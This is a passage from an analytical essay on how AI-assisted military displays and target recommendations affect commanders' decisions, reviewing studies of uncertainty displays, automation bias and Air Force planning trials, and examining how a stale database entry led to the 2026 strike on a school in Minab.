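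*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) tested displays closer to a commander's map. It simulated a battle on a common operational picture in TAK, a military map application, with AI proposing the identities of targets. One design printed the probabilities in a label beside each target, and the other showed a dot that revealed them when the user hovered over it. The researchers paused the battle at decision points to measure users' situation awareness, which was higher with the label. The study had few users and compared only two designs.

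The label may have helped because people who didn't hover over a dot otherwise saw no probability at all. Finger and Bisantz found that numbers added nothing, but their participants could already judge the probability from the fading.

A civilian experiment shows how the same display format can help in one case and hurt in another. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people choose replies to customers' emails with help from a simulated AI that ranked eight possible answers. Half saw a decimal score beside each answer, and half saw a traffic light. Participants knew that the AI's first choice was right 80% of the time. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the correct answer second.

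In one of these emails, the first answer scored 0.50 and the second 0.24. The traffic-light group saw a yellow light for the first and a red light for the second, which was the right answer. In that group, 84% chose it, against 96% of those who saw numbers. In the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. This time 88% of the traffic-light group got it right, against 66% of the number group. The matching lights may have encouraged people to read both answers, while the numbers still showed that one had a higher score.

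Across all ten emails, the groups scored almost the same (91% with traffic lights, 92% with numbers) and reported similar workloads. Markus and colleagues did not vary the order of the emails or which ones the AI got wrong, so some of the differences may come from the emails themselves. Still, a headquarters that chose between the two formats from one example could easily have picked either, depending on the example.

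### Experience, difficulty and speed

Experienced officers tend to gain less from a better display. In the submarine study, the tactics instructors did equally well with either format, probably because they had practised building the picture in their heads. Both formats included uncertainty information, so this doesn't mean that experts can do without it.

Uncertainty itself also affects novices more. In St. John and colleagues' second experiment, Marines chose among plans for a tactical problem in which uncertainty about the enemy's strength and position varied. Those with substantial experience in operations centres made much the same choices however uncertain the situation was, while less experienced Marines were more likely to wait when uncertainty was high. Waiting would be right if taking a second look carried little risk, but wrong if the enemy was about to attack, so the change could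 be an improvement or a loss of nerve.

Chung and Wark similarly report that showing uncertainty lengthened decision times for inexperienced users but not for experienced ones. They also found that it improved performance on relatively easy tasks but not on harder ones. That is discouraging for headquarters, where the easy cases probably need the least help. The studies they reviewed measured things like response time and users' confidence in the outcome, but did not test whether users understood the operational risks better.

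Speed matters in its own right. A submarine officer who waits for a perfect solution gives the other vessel time to detect the submarine or leave the area. Reading a probability for each of the 244 vehicles flagged in the invented launcher case would take about eight minutes, at two seconds each.

### Circles, colours and words that people misread

The edge of a position ellipse looks like a limit on where the target can be. Suppose the errors in a launcher's estimated position are independent and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 500 metres both north–south and east–west. A circle with a radius of 500 metres around the estimate then contains the launcher only 39% of the time. An officer who remembers that 68% of measurements fall within one standard deviation will expect more, but that figure applies to errors along a single line. To contain the launcher 95% of the time,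 the circle needs a radius of about 1,220 metres.

Someone who sends troops just outside the smaller circle, assuming the launcher is inside it, will therefore be wrong about its position more often than right. The opposite mistake is to take a large ellipse for a large unit or a wide danger area. Many people misread hurricane maps this way, thinking the forecast cone shows the size of the storm rather than where its centre may go.

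Faded symbols are ambiguous in a different way. A launcher that a drone definitely identified an hour ago and an unclear vehicle that it saw a minute ago might both appear faded. The first calls for a search of the surrounding area and the second for a closer look at the same spot. Fading may also be a weak signal of doubt. Gardony and colleagues cite research by MacEachren and colleagues in which people rated how intuitive they found six ways of drawing uncertainty. Fuzziness rated highest and transparency lowest.

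Colour can mislead a user who assumes it shows probability. On the submarine display, colours only linked each solution in the table to its line on the map. The officers had learned this, but someone used to traffic lights might have taken a green line for the most probable solution.

Readers interpret words such as "probable" differently. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for it, had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

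US intelligence agencies now attach probability ranges to terms such as "very likely", which means 80% to 95%. This reduces disagreement about what the terms mean, but a commander with a threshold of 90% still can't tell whether a "very likely" hostile vehicle is above or below it. A numerical probability avoids this problem, although Markus and colleagues note that people who want to know the uncertainty often find it hard to interpret. Gardony and colleagues add that even experts often misunderstand simple error bars.

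### Clutter, delay and the wish for a clear answer

Many officers would object that a commander has a staff to get a clear answer. If every symbol came with an ellipse, a percentage and a note about its age, the map would be unreadable, and the commander would have to redo the staff's work. St. John and colleagues describe how planning staffs deliberately remove uncertainty from what they present to keep it simple.

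The experiments partly support the idea that showing uncertainty leads to better decisions. Kirschenbaum and colleagues tested only one contact at a time, and they warn that near a coast or in a strait, several areas of uncertainty might overlap on an already crowded screen. Block (2013), in *Reducing Cognitive Load Using Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization*, argues that showing the sources of uncertainty informs the operator's decision but uses up limited attention. Adding text to graphics produced disappointing results, which suggests that more information can make a display worse.

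But a clear answer is useful only if the person who simplified it used the right threshold. A staff officer who calls a vehicle "hostile" when the probability is 60% has in effect decided that 60% is enough, and the commander may not know that anyone made that decision. Commanders' preferences are also weak evidence of which displays work best. Chung and Wark found that the displays people liked did not necessarily improve their decisions. Similarly, Smallman and St. John's participants preferred realistic maps but performed worse with them.

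One compromise is to hide the uncertainty until the user asks for it, but the TAK study suggests that people may not ask. Another compromise is to mark only the doubtful cases that could change a decision. With costs of 9 and 1 and a second look costing 0.5, those are the vehicles between 50% and 94%, so a vehicle at 5% or 99% would need no extra mark.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) sketches a submarine periscope display that warns the user when the software cannot decide whether a vessel is military or civilian. In its example, the software is unsure about a fishing boat because there is a harpoon on board, and coloured overlays show the user that the harpoon raised the "military" score. The display is a proposal from a defence supplier and a research institute, and it would give no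 warning if the software confidently labelled a fishing boat as military.

### When the confidence itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the displayed probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the display marks 100 vehicles as 95% likely to be hostile, but only 60 are. A commander who follows the 90% threshold hits 40 harmless vehicles. If hitting a harmless vehicle is nine times as bad as missing a hostile one, the total harm is 40 × 9 = 360. A commander who sees no probabilities and holds fire misses 60 hostile vehicles, for a total harm of 60. The displayed confidence makes the result six times worse, even though the commander read it correctly and applied the right rule.

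A displayed confidence estimate does no extra harm if the commander would have fired at every red diamond anyway. It is most dangerous when the user would otherwise have hesitated, like the soldiers who were careful about saying "enemy" until the display gave them an estimate. The Air Force's "confidently wrong" program shows how far stated confidence can exceed accuracy.

There is little direct evidence on how much incorrect stated probabilities harm military decisions. Finger and Bisantz, St. John and colleagues, and Kirschenbaum and colleagues tested different ways of displaying uncertainty, but not the effect of incorrect probabilities. In civilian work, Markus and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cao, Liu and Huang in which calibrated scores did not consistently lead to better results than uncalibrated ones. That may be because people don't use the scores precisely enough for calibration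 to matter. If so, they would not apply a 90% threshold precisely either.

Warning people about an error may not make up for it. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, studied an aid that showed where friendly forces were. The aid was less useful when its positions were ten seconds old, whether or not users knew about the delay. A user who knows that a position is out of date still can't tell from that where the person has gone since.

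*Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes uncertainty that forecasters can express directly as a number from a less precise kind that they express as confidence in the forecast. A display could show the first as "95% hostile" and the second as "not tested in snow". A commander on a snowy road who sees only the first can't tell whether the probability that the vehicle is hostile is really above the 90% threshold.

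## Do people decide better with AI advice on the display?

A confidence score leaves the reader to decide what to do. Many displays also give advice, by labelling a vehicle as hostile, ranking targets or proposing a weapon. Officials mostly report how fast people decide with this advice. To find out whether it improves decisions, researchers have to measure speed, whether people are right more often, and whether the person and the software together do better than either would alone.

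### What it takes to beat both the person and the software

Suppose software sorts 100 vehicles into hostile and harmless and gets 90 right, and an officer has the last word on each. If the officer wrongly overrules 9 of the 90 correct answers, the officer must catch 9 of the 10 errors just to match the software's score. The pair beats the software only if

errors the person corrects > correct answers the person spoils

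Better software is harder for an officer to improve on, because it leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to wrongly overrule. For the advice to help, the officer must also do better with the software than without it. If the officer would have got 95 answers right alone but gets 93 right with the software, the advice did harm.

In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2026), Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues made all these comparisons with an everyday task. They put 32 people aged 18 to 28 in a two-storey building and gave them 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines would serve them soonest, counting the walk and the queue. Everyone wore an augmented-reality headset, which showed a small flat map in some trials and in others drew the machines and queues in their real positions, visible through the walls.

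In half the trials a simulated AI also suggested a machine. The best choice earned one point, the two middling ones half a point and the worst nothing. In every eight trials, the AI suggested the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst once, so its own average was 0.75. The table shows the participants' median scores next to that figure:

| Display | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
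|---|---|---|---|
| Small map | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| See-through view | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

People using the map scored higher than the AI even without its advice, and the advice did not improve their scores. People using the see-through view scored slightly higher with advice, but they would have done better still by accepting every suggestion. The advice saved them less than a second per decision and saved map users no time.

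People using the see-through view followed nearly half of the AI's poor suggestions, against about a quarter with the map. Liu and colleagues had expected the see-through view to help people judge the advice. In interviews, most participants said that with the map they had made their own choice first and then looked at the AI's. With the see-through view they often started from the AI's suggestion, because figures in the queues overlapped and a machine behind a wall looked like a shorter walk than it was. Participants were equally confident in their choices with both displays.

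The see-through view helped people point to where their chosen machine was, so it might suit someone who has to walk there. The participants were civilians choosing a coffee machine, which is very different from choosing a target. But the experiment shows that the same advice can have different effects on different displays, depending on how easily people can check it. Liu and colleagues add that earlier studies have rarely found that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

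### Information or a recommendation

Advice can describe the situation or propose an action. Maven does both. It labels objects with yellow boxes and proposes a ranked list of weapons to use against them. Researchers began comparing the two kinds of advice well before operations rooms used machine learning.

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, gave people a simulated air-defence task with an imperfect aid that supplied either information about a target's status or a recommendation about it. The aid's errors did more damage when they came as recommendations.

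In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), eighteen participants matched targets with units that could fire at them. They were helped by an aid that organised the information or by one of three that recommended a choice. All the aids sped up decisions when they were right. When the aids were right 80% of the time, errors lowered accuracy more if the aid recommended a choice than if it only organised information. When they were right 60% of the time, errors from both kinds of aid lowered accuracy.

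A wrong recommendation tends to do more harm than a wrong label because it hides more steps. Suppose the software labels a fuel truck as a launcher. An officer who sees only the label still has to ask whether a launcher would be parked at a petrol station, whether it is worth a missile and what else is nearby, and may discover the mistake while answering any of these questions. If the display instead recommends that a particular battery fire at the vehicle, the recommendation already includes answers to those questions. The officer has to work backwards to find which answer was wrong, usually with less time than it would have taken to work forwards. The recommendation also includes a threshold for firing that the officer might not have chosen.

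The distinction between information and a recommendation is less clear on a real display than in a laboratory. The "F-14" tag on the Vincennes was only information, but it had almost the force of a recommendation to a crew that expected an attack. After the shootdown, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its prototype displays left the decision to the crew, but showed how a track's altitude and speed had changed and the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing.

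Recommendations do save more work when they are right, so a headquarters with very reliable software may reasonably accept that the occasional error will do more harm. Whether that choice makes sense depends on how often people follow the software when it is wrong.

### Cadets, civilians and unfamiliar aircraft

Kahn and colleagues measured this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had done the same experiment in 2022. To match the cadets, they included only those aged 25 or under who had attended university.

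Each participant had to say whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with time limits of ten or seven seconds. In the first five, the picture showed enough to work out the answer. The last five were harder, and some of those pictures hid one of the three features completely.

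After the participant answered, a message usually arrived with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. It described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and four of the eight kinds of message were wrong. These are the results for AI advice in the easier rounds:

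| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The modelled rates are about twice as high because they cover only the rounds in which the advice was wrong. The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which there was no wrong advice to follow. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by half of their 516 rounds gives 7.8%, and the same calculation for the public gives 18.0%. The small remaining gaps arise because the model also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it.

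Applying the same correction to the third row implies that the cadets rejected correct advice in about 89% of the rounds where they received it, and the public in 90%. These rates are strangely high, probably because the count includes people whose first answer was already right and who kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The 44% and 45% are therefore poor evidence that either group was averse to algorithms, or that aversion was much more common than automation bias, as the paper reports.

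The evidence for a difference in following wrong advice is stronger, but the cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful. The cadets knew more about AI and were less inclined to believe it is more accurate than people. But in the statistical model, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. If learning about AI protected the cadets, people who knew more about it should have made fewer of these errors.

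The cadets may simply have been less willing to change their minds. They changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did in both sets of figures the paper gives (6.5% against 11.6% in the text, 14% against 23% in a table). They did so about as often when the advice came from a human analyst as when it came from an AI, so their caution was not specific to AI.

The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. The gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, although five rounds give only a rough measure of each person's skill.

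Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the message described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). That adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, and the cadets had no way of finding out. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were accurate. A vendor's claim about testing could have the same effect on an officer who can't check it.

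The experiment has other limits. The participants were cadets, not commanders, and the two groups took part three years apart, one before ChatGPT was released and the other after. Participants never had to notice something the AI had missed, so the study covers only half of automation bias. Everyone saw the advice in the same form, so the study can't show whether a better display would have prevented errors. And because the advice was wrong half the time, it can't show whether reliable advice would have improved accuracy.

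### When the labels made no difference

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. That claim is doubtful, because an Australian team led by Dobos and Boshuijzen-van Burken had tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The trainees watched short films through the sight of a simulated remote gun. In each film a stranger appeared near friendly troops, sometimes carrying a weapon and sometimes a phone or camera. The trainees were allowed to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

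Some films had labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees did not decide significantly better with correct labels or significantly worse with wrong ones. In one set of films, the trainees were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. Correct labels made no measurable difference even there, where they should have been especially useful.

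Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. The researchers had also told them beforehand that the labels might be wrong, which could have led some to ignore the labels. Each trainee saw only 12 films, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Three studies together suggest that people lean on AI advice when they can't easily see the answer for themselves. Gardony and colleagues tested soldiers in a virtual street where the approaching figures were hard to make out, and the soldiers seemed to respond to an AI's threat estimate. Liu and colleagues found that participants relied more on the AI when they used the display that was harder to read. Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Ha and colleagues in which people accepted more suggestions on difficult tasks, even though the AI was less accurate on them.

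If so, the Australian result offers little reassurance about a headquarters. Unlike a gunner, who can see that a man has a camera, a commander looking at a red diamond can't see the vehicle it represents. The commander can check the label only against other items that the same software has put on the map.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested AI advice in something closer to a command post. In 2025 it ran three trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Small teams of developers had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and match them with targets. The three trials covered different tasks:

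| Trial | Task | People without AI | Results reported for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Deciding which actions are possible against a target or other object | No figure published with the claim | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2 | Choosing aircraft and weapons for targets | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds |
| DASH 3 | Planning across air, sea, space and cyberspace | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans viable |

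Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, gave the first result in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the trials, gave reporters the times for DASH 2 in September 2025. He added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

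In the general's example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Such a plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't check the weather against the type of sensor. An officer would immediately spot a plan to send tanks on an air mission, but needs time and expertise to catch this one.

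The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more favorable. It described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and reported that a single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true. More than half of the human plans in DASH 3 failed, so software could match human accuracy and still fail often.

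The measured times also end when the plans appear, before anyone has checked them. In DASH 2, the software saved nearly 16 minutes. Checking all ten of its plans would use up that time if each check took more than about 95 seconds. Staff could spend over five minutes on each of just three plans, but then the other seven would be of no use. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No staff could read them all, so they would have to trust the software to choose which ones to show.

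DASH 3 produced the most striking figures, but they depend on what "viable" means. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's account, uses the phrase "viable and tactically valid" without giving criteria or identifying the judges. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither account mentions whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. The Air Force also organised the trial and hopes to use the tools, and outsiders can't inspect the standard it applied.

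The comparison is also between the best tool and typical human performance. Seven teams took part, and the Air Force has not published the other six scores alongside the 97%. Someone choosing a tool before the trial would not have known which one would score highest.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, gave Breaking Defense several more reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and gave the operators an hour to solve them under pressure. Most of the operators had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use it. Ohlund said that none of the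 tools was ready for operational use.

The result still has some value, because staff do face unfamiliar problems in war, and software that retains every figure in a briefing has a real advantage over a tired planner who forgets some. But the trial can't show how the software would perform with incomplete or badly formatted data, or against experienced planners working on their usual problems.

The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. A high score in DASH 3 is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped sending infrared weapons into cloud.

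The 97% is also a score for the software alone. Participants described the AI's plans as a starting point, but the Air Force has not published a DASH 3 score for the plans they made from them. If the best tool is right 97% of the time and the people working with it are right 48% of the time on their own, their changes could easily make its plans worse. Frost predicted in the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently", but the published figures don't test this.

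The Air Force continued the series in 2026. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, Host (2026) reports that the service observed faster decisions in a trial called MASH. In ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Frost uses operator workload data from a later trial to argue that a well-designed team can free up operators' mental resources. A lighter workload might give operators more time to check the software's plans, or it might mean they have stopped checking.

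### "Accept, accept, accept"

The journalist Katrina Manson describes a US Army artillery targeter who distrusted AI targeting software at first but later came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).

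This is one unnamed soldier's experience, retold by a reporter, so it can't show how common the habit is. It also can't show that he made mistakes. If the software was right about 98 targets in 100, a targeter who examined every one carefully would click "accept" about as often as one who examined none. They would differ only in how they handled the other two, which the story doesn't cover. Other people may also have checked the targets before anyone fired.

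Manson also says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 afterwards. 5,000 a day is one every 17 seconds around the clock. One person could not check them properly, but 20 people always on duty would each have almost six minutes per target. The daily total is therefore not enough to tell whether people have time to check each target.

But the soldier also described his attitude changing over time, which the experiments don't cover. Kahn and colleagues' participants saw ten pictures, with no feedback on the advice. People used the tools for longer in the Air Force trials, and Henley reports that a lieutenant in DASH 3 described a similar change. She started as a sceptic and came to trust the software more, even though she thought some of its plans were only "about 80% solutions".

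Such trust may be well earned, but it can still leave people less prepared for the rare error. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The advice in the West Point experiment was wrong half the time, so officers who have watched a good system be right for months might follow its wrong advice more often than the cadets did, although the experiment can't show by how much.

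Surveys of soldiers' opinions about AI provide a different kind of evidence. Lushenko (2025), in *AI, Trust, and the War Room*, ran a conjoint experiment with US officers, in which people judge hypothetical systems with varying features so that researchers can work out which features affect their answers. According to Kahn and colleagues, this experiment and a related survey of cadets show that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. These results help predict which systems officers would accept. They don't show what the same officers would do with a wrong recommendation and 20 seconds to decide, which the officers may not know themselves.

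None of these studies measured commanders' decisions with a fielded system. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues called the evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI limited. They compare Maven's 20-person targeting cell with the one from the Iraq war, which is the closest they come to results from a fielded system, but the comparison doesn't show how often people accepted a wrong target or rejected a right one. The armed forces may have unpublished figures on this from exercises or operations.

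## How does an error reach the commander without being noticed?

An officer who accepts a wrong recommendation is rarely the only person who could have stopped it. Before the US military strikes a planned target, analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders normally review it in turn. But if they all read the same record and it is wrong, a serious error can get past all of them without extraordinary carelessness or bad luck.

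### Three reviewers, one record

Suppose three reviewers check a target list, and each catches 80% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that half of the errors can't be seen in the record that all three read. For example, the record describes a building as a barracks, but the army left years ago and the building is now a clinic. Nothing in the record contradicts the old description, so even a perfect reader would approve it. The reviewers still catch 80% of the visible errors but none of the hidden ones, and the share that gets through is

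0.5 + (0.5 × 0.008) = 0.504, or about 50%

The table shows how many of 1,000 errors remain as more people read the record:

| Reviewers | All errors visible in the record | Half of the errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 600 |
| Two | 40 | 520 |
| Three | 8 | 504 |
| Four | 2 | 501 |

When half of the errors are hidden, the fourth reviewer catches only about three of the 504 that remain. If the headquarters instead gives the fourth person a new photograph of each site, and that person catches only 30% of the remaining errors, that removes about 151. A mediocre check against a separate source can therefore catch far more errors than another careful reading of the same file.

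A headquarters could easily believe its reviewers miss 0.8% of errors when they actually miss half. Suppose it tests its three reviewers by planting mistakes in the records, such as swapped digits in a grid reference. Each reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, and someone multiplies the three 20% miss rates to get 0.8%. But the test covers only errors that a reader can find in the record, so it gives no information about the clinic.

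Reviewers can also miss the same errors even when every error is visible. Suppose that half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and that each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. Each reviewer catches 80% on average, but all three miss just over 2% of the errors, nearly three times the 0.8% expected if every error were equally hard to catch. The errors that the first reviewer misses are mostly hard ones, which the other two are likely to miss as well.

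The commander sees only the approvals. If ten targets on a list of 1,000 are wrong, three independent reviewers have about a 92% chance of catching all ten. But if half of such errors are hidden from all three reviewers, about five wrong targets will reach the commander, each with three approvals. Those approvals look like three pieces of evidence even though they all rest on the same one, as with double counting in data fusion.

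### How an old record comes to look new

Copying can hide how old an entry is and how little evidence supports it. A slide may cite a target folder that cites a database. Both citations are accurate, but neither shows that the database entry is based on one photograph from nine years ago.

Dates can mislead in the same way. In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a barracks in 2017, staff move the entry to a new database in 2024, and software recalculates the coordinates last night. A display that marks the entry "updated yesterday" gives the correct date for the file, but the observation is nine years old. If the software sorts by that date, the barracks will appear above a building that a drone filmed last week. Routine reviews can make this worse if each one resets the date. An entry that five people have glanced at will then look more recent than one that nobody has opened, even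 if nobody has observed either building since 2017.

People may also check less carefully when they know that others will check too. The analyst expects the targeting officer to ask for a new image before a strike, while the targeting officer assumes the analyst already has one. The lawyer takes the description of the building as a fact, and the commander sees that everyone has signed. If a reviewer who would catch 80% of visible errors alone catches only 40% as one of three, the three together miss

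0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%

One person working alone would miss 20% of errors. Software can have the same effect if staff believe it makes a check that it doesn't.

Time pressure affects some checks more than others. If reading a record takes one minute and comparing it with a second source takes ten, a reviewer with five minutes per target can read every record but can't make the comparison. The headquarters can report that it reviewed every target, even though it skipped the comparison, which is the step most likely to reveal an outdated record.

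### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The fullest account of what went wrong is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and more than two dozen other people, all of whom asked for anonymity. The officials described an accumulation of smaller decisions and missed opportunities rather than one catastrophic mistake.

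The school shared a block with a Revolutionary Guard navy base, and its building had once been part of that base. The two were separated between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis that draws on New York Times reporting. A fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Commercial satellite images suggest the work on walls and entrances was complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still classified the building as part of the base.

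At least one American noticed the change. In 2019 an analyst wrote remarks about the site in a digital intelligence tool, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which is also Bloomberg reporting. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the remarks never reached commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Reviewers looked at the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

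The missing link between two computer systems explains how the 2019 remark got lost, but not why later reviews didn't lead to a correction. The reviewers may not have recognised the school, may have recorded it in another unlinked tool, or may have thought that correcting the database was someone else's job. Each possibility would need a different remedy, and the public evidence doesn't show which is right.

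The age of the imagery is also puzzling. According to the New York Times, targeting officials were using pictures that nobody had updated in seven years. But a picture from 2019 would be newer than the walls and the play markings, so it might well have shown them. The picture may have been too coarse, the "seven years" may be approximate, or nobody may have looked closely. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, offers another explanation, which is that reviewers who didn't compare current images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. If so, a newer picture alone might not have revealed the error.

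Stale entries were a known problem in the MIDB target database, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned of the database's "long-standing deficiencies". MIDB's replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Bloomberg's June article in the Los Angeles Times also reports that in the mid-2010s some American target data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there.

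Under Pentagon doctrine, revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists (lists of places that forces must not attack). Comparing the two lists is therefore not an independent check. If a site's only entry wrongly classifies it as a naval base, the same error that put it on the target list will also keep it off the no-strike list.

### The first day of the war

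The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that the demand for such an attack had left less time to finalise targets. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that the Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Besides keeping the school on an old list, the wrong label may therefore have placed it in a group that planners especially wanted to hit.

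In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes. A rough calculation suggests that they could still have made time for one slower check. If comparing an old image with a new one takes ten minutes, 21 people could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. Somebody would have to assign the work, and the new images would have to exist. North Korea shows that collecting images can take much longer than looking at them.

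Some form of this check did exist. Albergotti writes that people usually review targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they send the target for further analysis by computer-vision software, which can compare satellite images in fine detail. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for this analysis at Minab. Because the detailed comparison starts only after a reviewer becomes suspicious, it can't catch an error that looks normal to the reviewer.

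Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional process in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether vetting took place.

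Another possible check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. The Biden administration had expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut staff across several of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, according to people with direct knowledge of the cuts.

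Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, which officials attributed both to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine. The specialists would have mapped the civilian surroundings and assessed whether civilians were likely to be present, using information that the target record didn't contain. A lawyer working from the same record couldn't have done this, and Just Security argues that legal review based on the outdated classification would not have found the error.

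It is uncertain whether the full team would have saved the school. Ten people dividing 1,000 targets would have had about 100 each, and they might not have chosen to examine Minab. But the staffing cuts removed a kind of check that the remaining ones did not provide. In the invented calculation, losing one of three reviewers who share a record barely changes the result when half of the errors are hidden, while losing the person with the new photograph changes it a great deal.

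### People, software or both

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some people at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some had expected the system to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It isn't clear why they expected this.

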